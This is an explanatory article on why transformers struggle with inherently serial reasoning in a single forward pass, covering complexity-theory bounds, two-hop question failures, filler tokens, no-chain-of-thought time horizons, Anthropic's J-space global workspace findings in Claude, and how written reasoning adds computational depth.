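All the cells in a row can update at once, but each row depends on the one above it, so the obvious way to find a cell a thousand rows down takes a thousand serial steps. A network could jump ahead by storing a table of results. A cell five rows down depends on 11 cells in the current row, so a table with 2¹¹, or 2,048, entries is enough to jump five rows. A network that did this in every layer would get through 160 rows in 32 layers. Jumping 20 rows at a time would require a table with 2⁴¹ entries, about 2.2 trillion. Liu and colleagues point out that making a network shallower often means making it exponentially wider.

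There is good reason to doubt that a cleverer shortcut exists. Rule 110 can carry out any computation given the right starting row, and mathematicians have proved that it is P-complete. This means we can efficiently translate any problem in P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, into a question about Rule 110. A parallel shortcut that worked for every starting row would therefore speed up all of those problems too.

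### What the hypothesis assumes

The theory concerns worst cases, and some cases are much easier. Under Rule 110, for example, a row of 0s stays a row of 0s forever, so predicting it takes no work. Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel method may handle most cases that come up in practice, or give approximate answers that are good enough. The theory also concerns how difficulty grows with input length, so we can't use it to predict the length at which a particular model will start to fail.

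Liu and colleagues have much stronger evidence for some of their examples than for others. There is a proof that Rule 110 is P-complete, while the claim about mathematical question answering is a conjecture. They also use Sudoku to illustrate serial work. In an easy puzzle a solver can fill many blanks independently, but in a hard one each blank depends on the others. The illustration is helpful but imperfect, because Sudoku on ever larger grids is NP-complete, and the known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that for problems harder than P, the amount of computation matters more than whether it is serial.

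Even the claim that Rule 110 is inherently serial assumes that TC is strictly smaller than P, which has not been proved. TC0 is contained in TC, and TC in P, and most theorists think that each class is strictly smaller than the next. If TC and P turned out to be equal, every problem in P, including Rule 110, would have a fast parallel solution.

Proving such separations is very hard. As of 2018, the best results for TC0 showed only that some problems need circuits slightly larger than their input. *Bootstrapping Results for Threshold Circuits "Just Beyond" Known Lower Bounds* (Chen and Tell, 2018) proved that a small improvement on these results would separate TC0 from NC1, a class that contains TC0 and lies within P. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR* (Nag, August 2026) proved that circuits two gates deep need close to *N*³ wires for a certain problem.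 The result doesn't cover deeper circuits, and the problem comes from a class that extends far beyond P.

AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory in autumn 2026, but the best-known results don't separate TC0 or TC from P. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about circuits that add and multiply numbers. It also mentions that the two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many theorists had assumed for more than two decades. Consensus among theorists is therefore weaker evidence than it once seemed. Still, a surprise about TC and P would make little difference to existing models, because a polynomial-size circuit can be far larger than any model anyone could build.

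### Joining two facts in one layer

Another approach, which requires no unproved assumptions, counts the bits that have to move from one part of the input to another. Suppose a prompt lists the birthplaces of *n* women, then lists *n* people with their mothers, and then asks where Ann's mother was born. Answering requires composing two functions, *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *x* is Ann, *g* gives a person's mother and *f* gives a woman's birthplace.

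*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves that a single attention layer cannot do this when *n* is large. The proof uses three people who each hold part of the input. Faye knows all the birthplaces, Grace knows all the mothers, and Xavier knows only that the question is about Ann. Grace can send Xavier a message of any length, so she can tell him that Ann's mother is Beth. But Faye has to send her message without knowing that Xavier needs Beth's birthplace. To be sure of including it, she has to send the whole list, which takes *n* log₂ *n* bits if there are *n* possible birthplaces.

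An attention layer is in the same position. It has several heads, each of which looks at the other tokens and returns a weighted average of vectors computed from them. The weights depend on what the last position contains when the layer starts, which is Ann and not Beth. From the list of birthplaces, each head therefore passes on only a weighted sum of vectors, which is *d* numbers, and the total of the weights, which is one more. If there are *H* heads and each number has a precision of *p* bits, the layer must get some questions wrong whenever

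*H*(*d* + 1)*p* < *n* log₂ *n*

If a layer has 32 heads that each pass on 128 numbers at 16 bits, the left side is 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits. The right side exceeds this when *n* is above about 5,300. For 10,000 people, the layer would need to pass on about 133,000 bits, about twice as many as it can. If each head passed on the full 4,096 numbers, the limit would rise to about 124,000 people.

A second layer removes the problem. The first layer can write "Beth" into the residual stream at the last position, and the second can then look up Beth's birthplace directly, which takes only a few bits. Without this serial step, a layer has to carry everything that might turn out to matter, however wide it is.

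*Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer with standard attention cannot compose two functions if its size grows more slowly than every fixed power of *n*. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) gives a similar result for one layer of a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token. *Poly-attention* (2026) avoids the limit by changing the attention operation, and describes a mechanism in which one head can compose any chosen number of functions.

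Adding layers raises the limit but doesn't remove it. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the communication argument to models with *L* layers that have to compose *L* functions in sequence. Such a model fails on long inputs unless its vectors get wider as the input gets longer.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) analyses idealised models with any fixed number of layers, in which attention can use a token's position only in restricted ways. For a long input of 2*N* tokens, about *C* log₂ *N* bits from the first half are enough to compute everything the model does in the second half. *C* depends on the model but not on *N*, so doubling the input adds only *C* bits. If a task makes the second half depend on many details of the first, the model has to grow with the input, for example by adding layers, heads or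 precision.

Real models have dozens of layers, and an ordinary two-step question involves only a few facts. None of these theorems implies that a model will fail on such a question.

### Two-hop questions

A two-hop question joins two facts through a middle term that the question doesn't name, such as "Where was Ann's mother born?" Models often get these questions wrong even when they give both facts correctly on their own. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on questions that join two to four real-world facts, and also asked about each fact separately. Among the 1,029 two-hop questions for which the model gave both single facts correctly, it got 420 (41%) wrong. The figure was 59% for both three-hop and four-hop questions.

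Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked for the cause by training an eight-layer transformer on made-up facts. The training data stated every fact on its own, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop questions. They then tested the model on new two-hop questions that mixed facts from the two groups. The model learned to answer perfectly when both facts had appeared in two-hop training questions, and with longer training it also improved when only the second fact had. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

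The order of the layers explains this. Suppose the model has learned that Beth was born in Lima. When the question names Beth, the lower layers look up Lima and the upper layers only have to pass it to the output. In the two-hop question, the lower layers first have to work out that Ann's mother is Beth. By then, the signal has moved past the layers that connect Beth with Lima, and the upper layers never learned that connection. In support of this, Zhang and colleagues found that the upper layers did little more than apply a fixed linear transformation when the question involved a single fact, but did more complicated work when it involved two hops.

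Two remedies worked. In the first, the researchers trained the upper layers further on the single facts, presented as internal vectors instead of text. This substantially improved the answers to two-hop questions, even though the extra training included none. In the second, they made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that the result of the first lookup was processed by the same weights again. This model answered all types of two-hop question reliably.

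This is strong evidence about the cause in the small model, because the looped design makes the same facts available at a later step without adding depth or width. In a single pass, a result reaches only the layers above the one that produced it, whereas in a global workspace any specialist can use a result as soon as it is broadcast. Large models may store important facts in several layers, so the same fault may not explain all of their errors.

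*Layer-Order Inversion* also gives a reason to doubt that large models always take the steps in order. The researchers copied internal vectors from one prompt into another and used the text the model then produced to identify which names each vector encoded. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, they could detect the final answer at about layer 4 on average, earlier than the first middle term at about layer 6. They suggest that early layers recall many associated names at once and later attention layers select among them. Such a model can sometimes reach an answer without completing the chain, so success on a question about famous people is weak evidence of serial reasoning. However, vectors from early layers are noisy, and the researchers did not find the reversal in two-hop questions.

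Using invented people removes most of these associations. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports 64 training runs of transformers and other designs with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of text. In one test, the prompt gives the birth years of three people and, for each of three others, names the one of the first three born in the same year. The model must then complete a sentence such as "Bob was born in the year of". Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%.

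With no other text in the prompt, almost every model scored within five points of guessing. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text. The same models scored at least 99% when the prompt stated the year directly. Changing the wording or asking about cities and colleges made no real difference.

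Neither width nor depth can explain the result, because the task involves only three people, far fewer than the thousands at which the communication limit applies, and requires only two layers, while the models have 32. Allen-Zhu thinks the models have not learned the skill from ordinary text, and he recommends adding simple reasoning examples early in training. He also cites an experiment in which a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters learned a multi-step lookup task almost perfectly from data designed to teach it. The 8-billion-parameter models he tested are small by current standards and had not yet had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Larger models can do better, but these results show that a model's design may allow a kind of reasoning that its training never produces.

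### Filler tokens

Some larger models do better when researchers put meaningless filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 50, between the question and the answer. The model computes a separate vector for each filler token at every layer, so it can do more work in parallel.

Filler tokens, such as dots, give the model no extra serial depth. A filler position can read from the question, and the answer position can read from the filler, but each transfer uses a layer. In a 32-layer model, the longest chain of dependent steps is still 32 layers long, however many dots there are. This holds even if the model writes the dots itself, one pass at a time, because a dot can't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer the way a written word can. In complexity theory terms, a polynomial number of filler tokens makes the circuit wider but leaves it in TC0.

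*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four kinds of question. The table shows the share of correct answers without filler and with one of the most effective amounts of filler.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact and add a number | The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
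| Recall two facts and add them | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Two-hop question about spelling | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve linked equations | *a* = 51, *b* = 2*a* − 21; find 3*b* − 79 | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet all helped about equally, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question did not help at all, which makes sense because computation at those positions cannot use the question. Brauer and colleagues also describe earlier work by Ryan Greenblatt, in which 300 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. The effect isn't universal. Qwen 3, another large open model, improved slightly on the spelling task and not at all on addition.

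The linked equations gained the most, which is surprising because each step depends on the result of the one before. In the example, the model must double 51 to get 102, subtract 21 to get 81, triple that to get 243 and subtract 79 to get 164. Filler could not have helped if the number of layers had been the obstacle. It seems more likely that the models had enough layers for four small calculations but too little room at the answer position to do them reliably.

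Brauer and colleagues examined the internal vectors to see how the models used the extra positions. Without filler, the intermediate results of the equations appeared one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With filler, they appeared in the same layer order but across many positions. When the model wrote its reasoning out, each result appeared just before the model wrote it. The filler computation looked like an ordinary single pass spread over more positions rather than a hidden chain of thought.

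When DeepSeek V3 failed to add two facts, the vectors usually showed both numbers in the filler region but not their sum. The model had retrieved the numbers but not combined them, much as in the two-hop failures. This may be why filler improved its score on that task by only three points.

To test whether the models use these vectors, the researchers copied the filler region from one question into another that differed only in the fact to recall. The answer to the first question rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of outputs, and in 13% of cases it became the model's answer. The filler positions therefore influence the answer, but information clearly reaches it by other routes too.

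### How much the best models can do

Adding a few numbers is a small part of reasoning. In June 2026, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues published *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a much broader measurement of what models can do without a chain of thought (CoT). They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Their prompts and output formats prevented the models from writing any reasoning before the answer.

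They measured each question's difficulty by how long it takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its success rate to the logarithm of this time. The model's time horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%, which was about three minutes for GPT-5.5. As a check, they also counted how many reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve each question. GPT-5.5 could answer about half of the questions on which o3-mini wrote about 1,500 tokens.

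In three minutes, a person could make up to 1,800 deliberate choices at a tenth of a second each, although reading and writing take up much of that time. A forward pass probably has at most a few hundred stages in sequence. To match the person, a model must do many things in parallel or recall results that the person has to work out.

The measurement can't distinguish between these two possibilities, because some of the benchmarks mainly test knowledge. It also doesn't strictly measure single passes, since some answers run to many tokens, which lets the model use what it has already written, and some tasks involve several turns. When the researchers had no data on how long a task takes people, they ran small trials or used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7. The measurement could also understate a model's real ability, because a model trained to reason in writing may do unusually badly when it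 has to answer immediately.

The time horizon without written reasoning has doubled about every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). The trend changed little when Ward and colleagues used only questions with measured human times or left out any one model. They compare it with an earlier study by Kwa and colleagues, in which the horizon doubled about twice as fast, every 182 days, on software tasks where models could write out their reasoning.

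Ward and colleagues report that the two trends separated after GPT-4, and they attribute most of the later gains to written reasoning. That fits the theory, because writing gives a model as many further passes as it needs. But the two studies used different tasks, and the interval for the single-pass doubling time is wide enough to change the conclusion. If the true doubling time were 167 days, single passes would have improved slightly faster than the systems that reason in writing.

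The growth doesn't conflict with a fixed number of steps, since each new model can have more layers, more stored knowledge and better training than the last. To find out how much the added layers contributed, researchers would have to vary the number of layers while keeping the training data and total parameter count fixed.

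## The shared workspace found inside Claude

To answer "Where was Ann's mother born?" in one pass, a model has to carry the mother's name, "Beth", from the layer that works it out to the layer that uses it. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the company's Claude models keep many such unspoken results in a common format that many parts of the network can read. They compare this to the global workspace in the brain. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked key results on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Opus 4.5. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

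### The Jacobian lens

In experiments on people, researchers usually count information as conscious if the person can report it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore searched the residual stream for patterns that make the model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later in the text. They call their method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

Changing one number in the vector at a given layer and token position slightly alters the final-layer vectors at that position and at later ones. For very small changes, doubling the change doubles the effect. A Jacobian is a table of the ratio of effect to change for each pair of numbers. If raising the third number by 0.01 raises the fifth number of a final-layer vector by 0.02, the entry for that pair is 2.

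A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever it is using the word for at that moment. In a question about legs, for example, the pattern for "spider" also pushes the model towards "8". To isolate the general tendency, the researchers average over token positions and a thousand prompts:

*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*z*(*t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

Here *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the vector at layer ℓ and position *t*, and *z*(*t*′) is the final vector at position *t*′, which is either *t* or a later position. Every transformer already has a matrix, *U*, that turns its final vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The lens applies that matrix to the translated vector:

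lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* · norm(*J*(ℓ) *h*))

The norm step rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This produces a ranked list of the words that the vector would, on average, lead the model to output.

An older method, the logit lens, applies *U* directly to the vector, as if every layer used the same format as the final layer. It works well in late layers but produces mostly noise in earlier ones. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's output from each layer, so it tends to show the final answer and miss the intermediate steps.

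The J-lens gives each token its own vector at each layer. J-space at that layer is the set of vectors that can be built by adding a few of these J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The definition limits how many can be added because a vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has numbers, so mixing enough J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any activity. The J-space part of the model's activity is the closest match to that activity within J-space. J-space consists of patterns in the same residual stream that carries everything else, so it is not a separate component with its own wiring.

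### Swapping spider for ant

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it at intermediate layers. To find out whether the model uses it, the researchers measured how much of the activity lay along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", and exchanged the two amounts. If *a* is the amount of "spider" and *b* the amount of "ant", the new activity is

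*h*′ = *h* + (*b* − *a*) · spider + (*a* − *b*) · ant

With 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", for example, the swap leaves 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" and changes nothing else. After the researchers did this at every token position, the model's top answer changed to 6.

The same method works on plans. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model had "fight" in its J-space before it began the next line, which ended in "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" in the J-space made the line end in "morning light", changing the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme.

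Gurnee and colleagues then tried 50 two-hop prompts, swapping each middle term for a random alternative of the same type. The answer matching the new term became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle term took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. If the middle-term swaps worked only because the vector for "ant" already contains some "6", both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth.

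Other patterns might carry the middle term just as well, so the researchers also built a representation of each term without using the lens. They averaged the model's activity over prompts that implied the term through different clues, and subtracted the average for all terms. They divided the result into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variance, a measure of its share of the pattern's overall strength. They swapped each part separately on 90 two-hop prompts.

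| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| The J-space part of the averaged pattern | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space contents held fixed | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder worked mostly by causing later layers to rebuild the new term in J-space. Most of the effect therefore passes through a small share of the activity. Some of the other activity may still be needed to work out what goes into J-space.

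A workspace should also make one result available for many uses. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test with four questions about France. Making the same swap from "France" to "China" for each question changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese, the continent to Asia and the currency to the yuan. If the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the same swap would not have changed all four answers.

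The effect was less reliable outside geography. In 192 trials covering countries, months, animals and number words, Gurnee and colleagues redirected the answer 76 times, or 101 times when they doubled the swap's strength. The normal swap succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of 48 with number words. Swaps failed mostly when the original word was only weakly present in J-space. The model may handle small numbers outside J-space, or represent them there in a form that single-token vectors don't match.

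### A sum worked out across the layers

Opus 4.5 can answer (4+17)*2+7 correctly in a single pass. Gurnee and colleagues give each layer's depth on a scale from 0 at the input to 100 at the output. The intermediate results, 21 and 42, and the answer, 49, are all absent from J-space in the first third of the network and then begin to rise together. The number 21 reaches the top of the lens's list at a depth of about 71, followed by 42 about eight points later and 49 only in the last few layers.

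To check that the model uses the numbers at those depths, the researchers changed one value at a time, using averaged activity instead of the lens. Changing 21 altered the answer only at a depth of around 71, changing 42 only at around 79, and changing 49 only in the last few layers.

In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made 70 the top answer, because 63 + 7 = 70. Replacing 21 with 63 made it 133, because 63 × 2 + 7 = 133. The lens also showed the word "doubled", and replacing that with "tripled" gave 70, or 21 × 3 + 7. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition outside J-space.

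One serial step of this kind takes several layers. J-space has meaningful contents only between depths of about 38 and 92. If every step needed eight points of depth, as the doubling did, six or seven steps would fit in that range. This estimate is rough because some steps may need fewer layers or happen elsewhere.

### What the model can do without it

Global workspace theory predicts that practised operations can bypass the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by replacing "Spanish" with "French" while Sonnet 4.5 answered questions about a Spanish passage. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish and notice when the researchers inserted a French sentence. The pattern was similar across eight passages.

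Line lengths gave a clearer result. When the model continues text with a fixed line width, it has to track the number of characters. During this task no numbers appeared in J-space, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked the model how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model can evidently use a count without putting it in J-space, and put it there when a question requires it.

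The researchers also removed the main contents of J-space by deleting the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token position across a band of layers. They spared the vectors for the ten words that the intact model was most likely to output next, so that the ablation would disrupt the model's reasoning more than its choice of next word. The light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers. The table shows the effects on Sonnet 4.5 across fourteen tasks.

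| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no change, even in the heavy version | Multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, copying an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
| Fell well below the intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop questions, analogies, trivia, summaries, translation, sonnets, decoding a simple cipher |
| Held up much better with written steps than without | School mathematics problems, tested both ways |

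Accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero in the heavy version, while most predictions of ordinary text changed much less. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model needs J-space to build an abstract description of a situation and then use it flexibly.

However, the two groups of tasks do not divide neatly into reasoning and routine work. The model did badly on trivia questions, which mostly test recall. The tasks it could still do well mostly ask it to choose, label or copy something, while the tasks on which its performance collapsed ask it to produce new words. The lens finds patterns by their effect on future words, and the ablation spared only words the model was about to produce. Some of the damage may therefore have been to the model's ability to plan what to say.

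A plausible explanation for the mathematics result is that the model can write "21" and read it back later instead of keeping it in J-space until the next step. But writing also gives the model more passes and more chances to correct itself, and the experiment doesn't separate these benefits from having somewhere to store results.

### How much J-space holds

Gurnee and colleagues estimated the number of active vectors by rebuilding the model's activity from J-lens vectors until adding another one helped no more than adding a random vector. The typical number was about 25. Together these vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random vectors explained.

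Twenty-five vectors may represent fewer than 25 ideas. After the model had read only the word "shark", its J-space also contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". The researchers therefore gave it lists of 80 words and counted a word as present if it was among the lens's top 25 at any layer in the workspace range. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any time, however long the list became. At a single layer, one or two were present.

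When all 80 words in a list came from one category, such as animals, nearly all of them were present in the workspace after the model had read only the first few. The model was representing the category rather than remembering each animal separately. When a list switched from animals to colours, a single colour removed most of the animals.

When a word drops out of J-space, the model can still use attention to retrieve information from earlier positions. The small capacity therefore limits what the model has ready to use at one position more than it limits what the model can recover from the text. People have no comparable store unless they write things down.

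J-space can be roughly estimated to hold much less information than the residual stream it is part of, but more than a written token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, specifying which 25 vectors are active takes about 330 bits. A residual stream of 4,096 numbers holds about 65,000 bits, and one written token carries at most 17. Including the strengths of the vectors would raise the 330-bit figure, while accounting for overlap between related words would lower it.

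The researchers also tested whether two tasks compete for this space. They asked the model to copy out an unrelated sentence while thinking about citrus fruits and farm animals. Both topics often appeared at the same token position, at about the rate chance would predict. When the model instead had to think about citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2, the two rarely appeared together. At positions where one was present, the other also appeared 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that took the second task from a different prompt.

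This interference did limited harm. The answer, 7, reached the lens's top five somewhere in the response in 95% of trials when the model only had to do the sum, and in 72% when it also had to think about fruit. The model seems to have thought about fruit at some token positions and done the arithmetic at others. People doing two tasks at once must delay one of the choices, but the model runs a new pass at every token and can use different passes for different tasks. The test measured what appeared in J-space while the model copied a sentence, so it does not show how often the model would have written the wrong answer.

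### Comparison with the human workspace

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of workspace theory, discussed the work with the Anthropic team before publication. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call it a landmark and see close parallels in how J-space supports both reports and reasoning, but they also describe several important differences.

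One concerns ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the human workspace. In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown this in the model, and the Anthropic team then ran further experiments. The team replaced a country name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of two countries in varying proportions. In the early layers, the model's activity changed gradually with the blend. From a depth of about 38, it stayed close to one country and switched sharply to the other as the proportions changed.

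This looks like ignition, but activity outside J-space also became sharply divided, though somewhat deeper in the network. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the switch is specific to the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache had also suggested varying the contrast of an image, which would be closer to the tests used on people.

The researchers thought 25 active concepts were too many to closely match human working memory, which holds three or four items. They suspected that the lens counts several aspects of one object or scene separately, and that the real contents might be a single "state of mind". Later results with word lists support the first of these ideas. They still think it is unclear whether the model's limits resemble human ones.

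For serial reasoning, the most important difference between Claude and the brain is that a forward pass has no loops. In the brain, signals travel back and forth between regions and can sustain a thought for many cycles. Dehaene and Naccache accept that successive layers can do some of what loops do, and that the model also creates a loop when it writes tokens and reads them back. Gurnee and colleagues make a similar point and add that a single pass can imitate a loop only for as many steps as it has layers.

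Another comparison used sentences that implied a concept without naming it. One mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to the prefrontal cortex's role in holding back an automatic response.

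### Limits of the lens and tests on an open model

The lens has one vector per token, but many concepts span several tokens. It shows blackmail only as "black", and prompt injection, a way of hiding instructions in text that a model reads, as two separate words. Gurnee and colleagues built another version for longer words, using contexts in which each word would naturally come next. Swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven with this version changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German, but swapping the vectors for the names' first tokens did not. The original method therefore misses some of what the model has available.

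Even a complete list of concepts would not show how they fit together. For example, "dog", "man" and "bites" could mean that the dog bites the man or that the man bites the dog. The researchers also could not make sense of some lists, and they don't know what determines which information enters J-space. J-space appears empty in early layers, but this could be a failure of the lens. They have not established how the workspace varies with model size.

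Anthropic published several invited responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, writing for the nonprofit Eleos AI Research, accept that the model has a set of representations it can use flexibly and report. They are less sure that these representations form one connected stream, with shared rules for what gets in and shared effects on the rest of the network. They add that the Anthropic team did not show that the model has the separate specialist modules a workspace is supposed to connect.

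Their doubt matters for the idea of a bottleneck because, if arithmetic and creative writing use different routes with little influence on each other, no single channel limits both. Butlin and colleagues also warn against inferring a small capacity from the number of active vectors, since the model may be using concepts that the lens cannot detect.

Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence for shared machinery. They identified the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that copy J-space contents between positions most strongly and accurately. When they disabled these heads, the rate at which the model reported an artificially inserted concept fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling the same number of random heads did not cause such a drop. Butlin and colleagues find this evidence inconclusive, because the heads' scores are averages and each head might carry only a fragment of J-space.

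Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. Nanda was persuaded that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, and reported replicating the core claims. The individual results were mixed:

| Test on Qwen 3.6 27B | Result |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
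| Bringing a concept to mind on request | Moderate success |
| Division of the layers into distinct bands | Similar to Claude, but less clean |
| Multilingual prompts and typing errors | Replicated |
| Two-hop facts | Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the middle term |
| Rhyme planning and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

The tests most relevant to multi-step reasoning had the worst results. Nanda suggests the two-hop questions were too easy. The vectors for France and Paris may both contain a general "Frenchness", so a model could combine that with "capital city" and reach Paris without first working out the country. Nanda thinks experimental error or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain the failure of the rhyme and arithmetic tests.

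Results from other open models make it less likely that the findings are peculiar to Claude. Brauer and colleagues saw the intermediate results of linked equations appear in order across the layers of DeepSeek V3. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work by Li and colleagues, who used the logit lens to find the middle term of two-hop questions and changed the answer by editing that term. The evidence that models form intermediate results is therefore broader than the evidence that they have one unified workspace.

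### Whether the narrow channel helps or limits reasoning

Gurnee and colleagues replaced or removed the contents of J-space and found that flexible reasoning depends on it. Disrupting this channel would impair reasoning whether it was narrow or wide, and they did not test a wider one, so their experiments don't show whether widening it would help.

The case that the workspace has a shared format is much stronger than the case that it is small. When one edit changes the answers to four questions about a country, several parts of the network must be using the same representation. This fits Goyal and Bengio's argument that specialists need a common language to combine their knowledge. Nanda compares this to well-organised software, in which many parts of a program use the same interface. Neither argument requires the workspace to be small, since a model could have hundreds of concepts available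 at once in the same format.

J-space may also be small even if its capacity is not limited. Few concepts may be relevant at any one moment, in which case 25 active vectors would show how much the model needs rather than how much it can hold. Grammar and other routine processing may take up most of the remaining activity.

The best evidence for a real limit is that holding a concept and doing arithmetic interfere with each other. Filler tokens also improve performance on linked equations, which suggests that a single position has too little room, but those experiments did not measure J-space. A more direct test would increase the number of unrelated items a problem requires while keeping the number of steps the same.

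None of these experiments tests whether a narrower channel produces better abstractions. That would require training models with channels of different widths, but J-space has no width setting to vary because it emerged during training.

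## Reasoning written out as text

Writing out its reasoning lets a model work through more sequential steps than fit in a single forward pass, which has a fixed depth. When the model writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result back at the first layer and use the whole network for the next step. Most leading models now reason this way, often for thousands of tokens before they answer.

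### How a written token adds depth

Suppose a 32-layer model works out at layer 20 that Ann's mother is Beth, but looks up birthplaces at layer 8. It can't look up Beth's birthplace in the same pass, because layer 8 has already run. If the model writes "Beth", the word enters the next pass at the first layer, and layer 8 can find where she was born. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the result to zero. Each serial step now takes a whole forward pass, and 100 written tokens allow up to 3,200 layers of dependent computation instead of 32.

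Li and colleagues prove that a transformer writing *T* tokens can simulate any Boolean circuit with about *T* gates, however deep the circuit is. The model evaluates one gate per token, so a bigger circuit takes more tokens but no more layers. For example, a circuit might compute "NOT *a*, AND *b*", with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. On the first pass, attention fetches *a*, the next stage flips it, and the model writes 1. On the second pass, attention fetches that 1 and *b*, and the model writes the answer, 1.

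How much a model gains depends on how fast the number of written tokens grows with the input length, *n*. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out most of the results in the table below in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, and Li and colleagues tightened the result in the second row.

| Tokens written | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
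| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About *n* | Also every task that needs a fixed number of internal states, such as tracking five cups through a long shuffle |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

The second row shows no gain from a few extra passes because a short chain has few possible contents. If each token is a 0 or a 1, ten tokens can form only 1,024 different chains, and a parallel circuit can try them all at once and keep the one that is consistent. A chain of 1,000 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, which is too many to try this way.

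These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume an idealised form of attention and numerical precision that grows with the length of the text, while Li and colleagues allow a different model for each input length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys later results, including a proof that transformers with ordinary attention can simulate any computer program if the chain can be arbitrarily long. If TC0 turned out to equal P, the first and last rows would describe the same problems.

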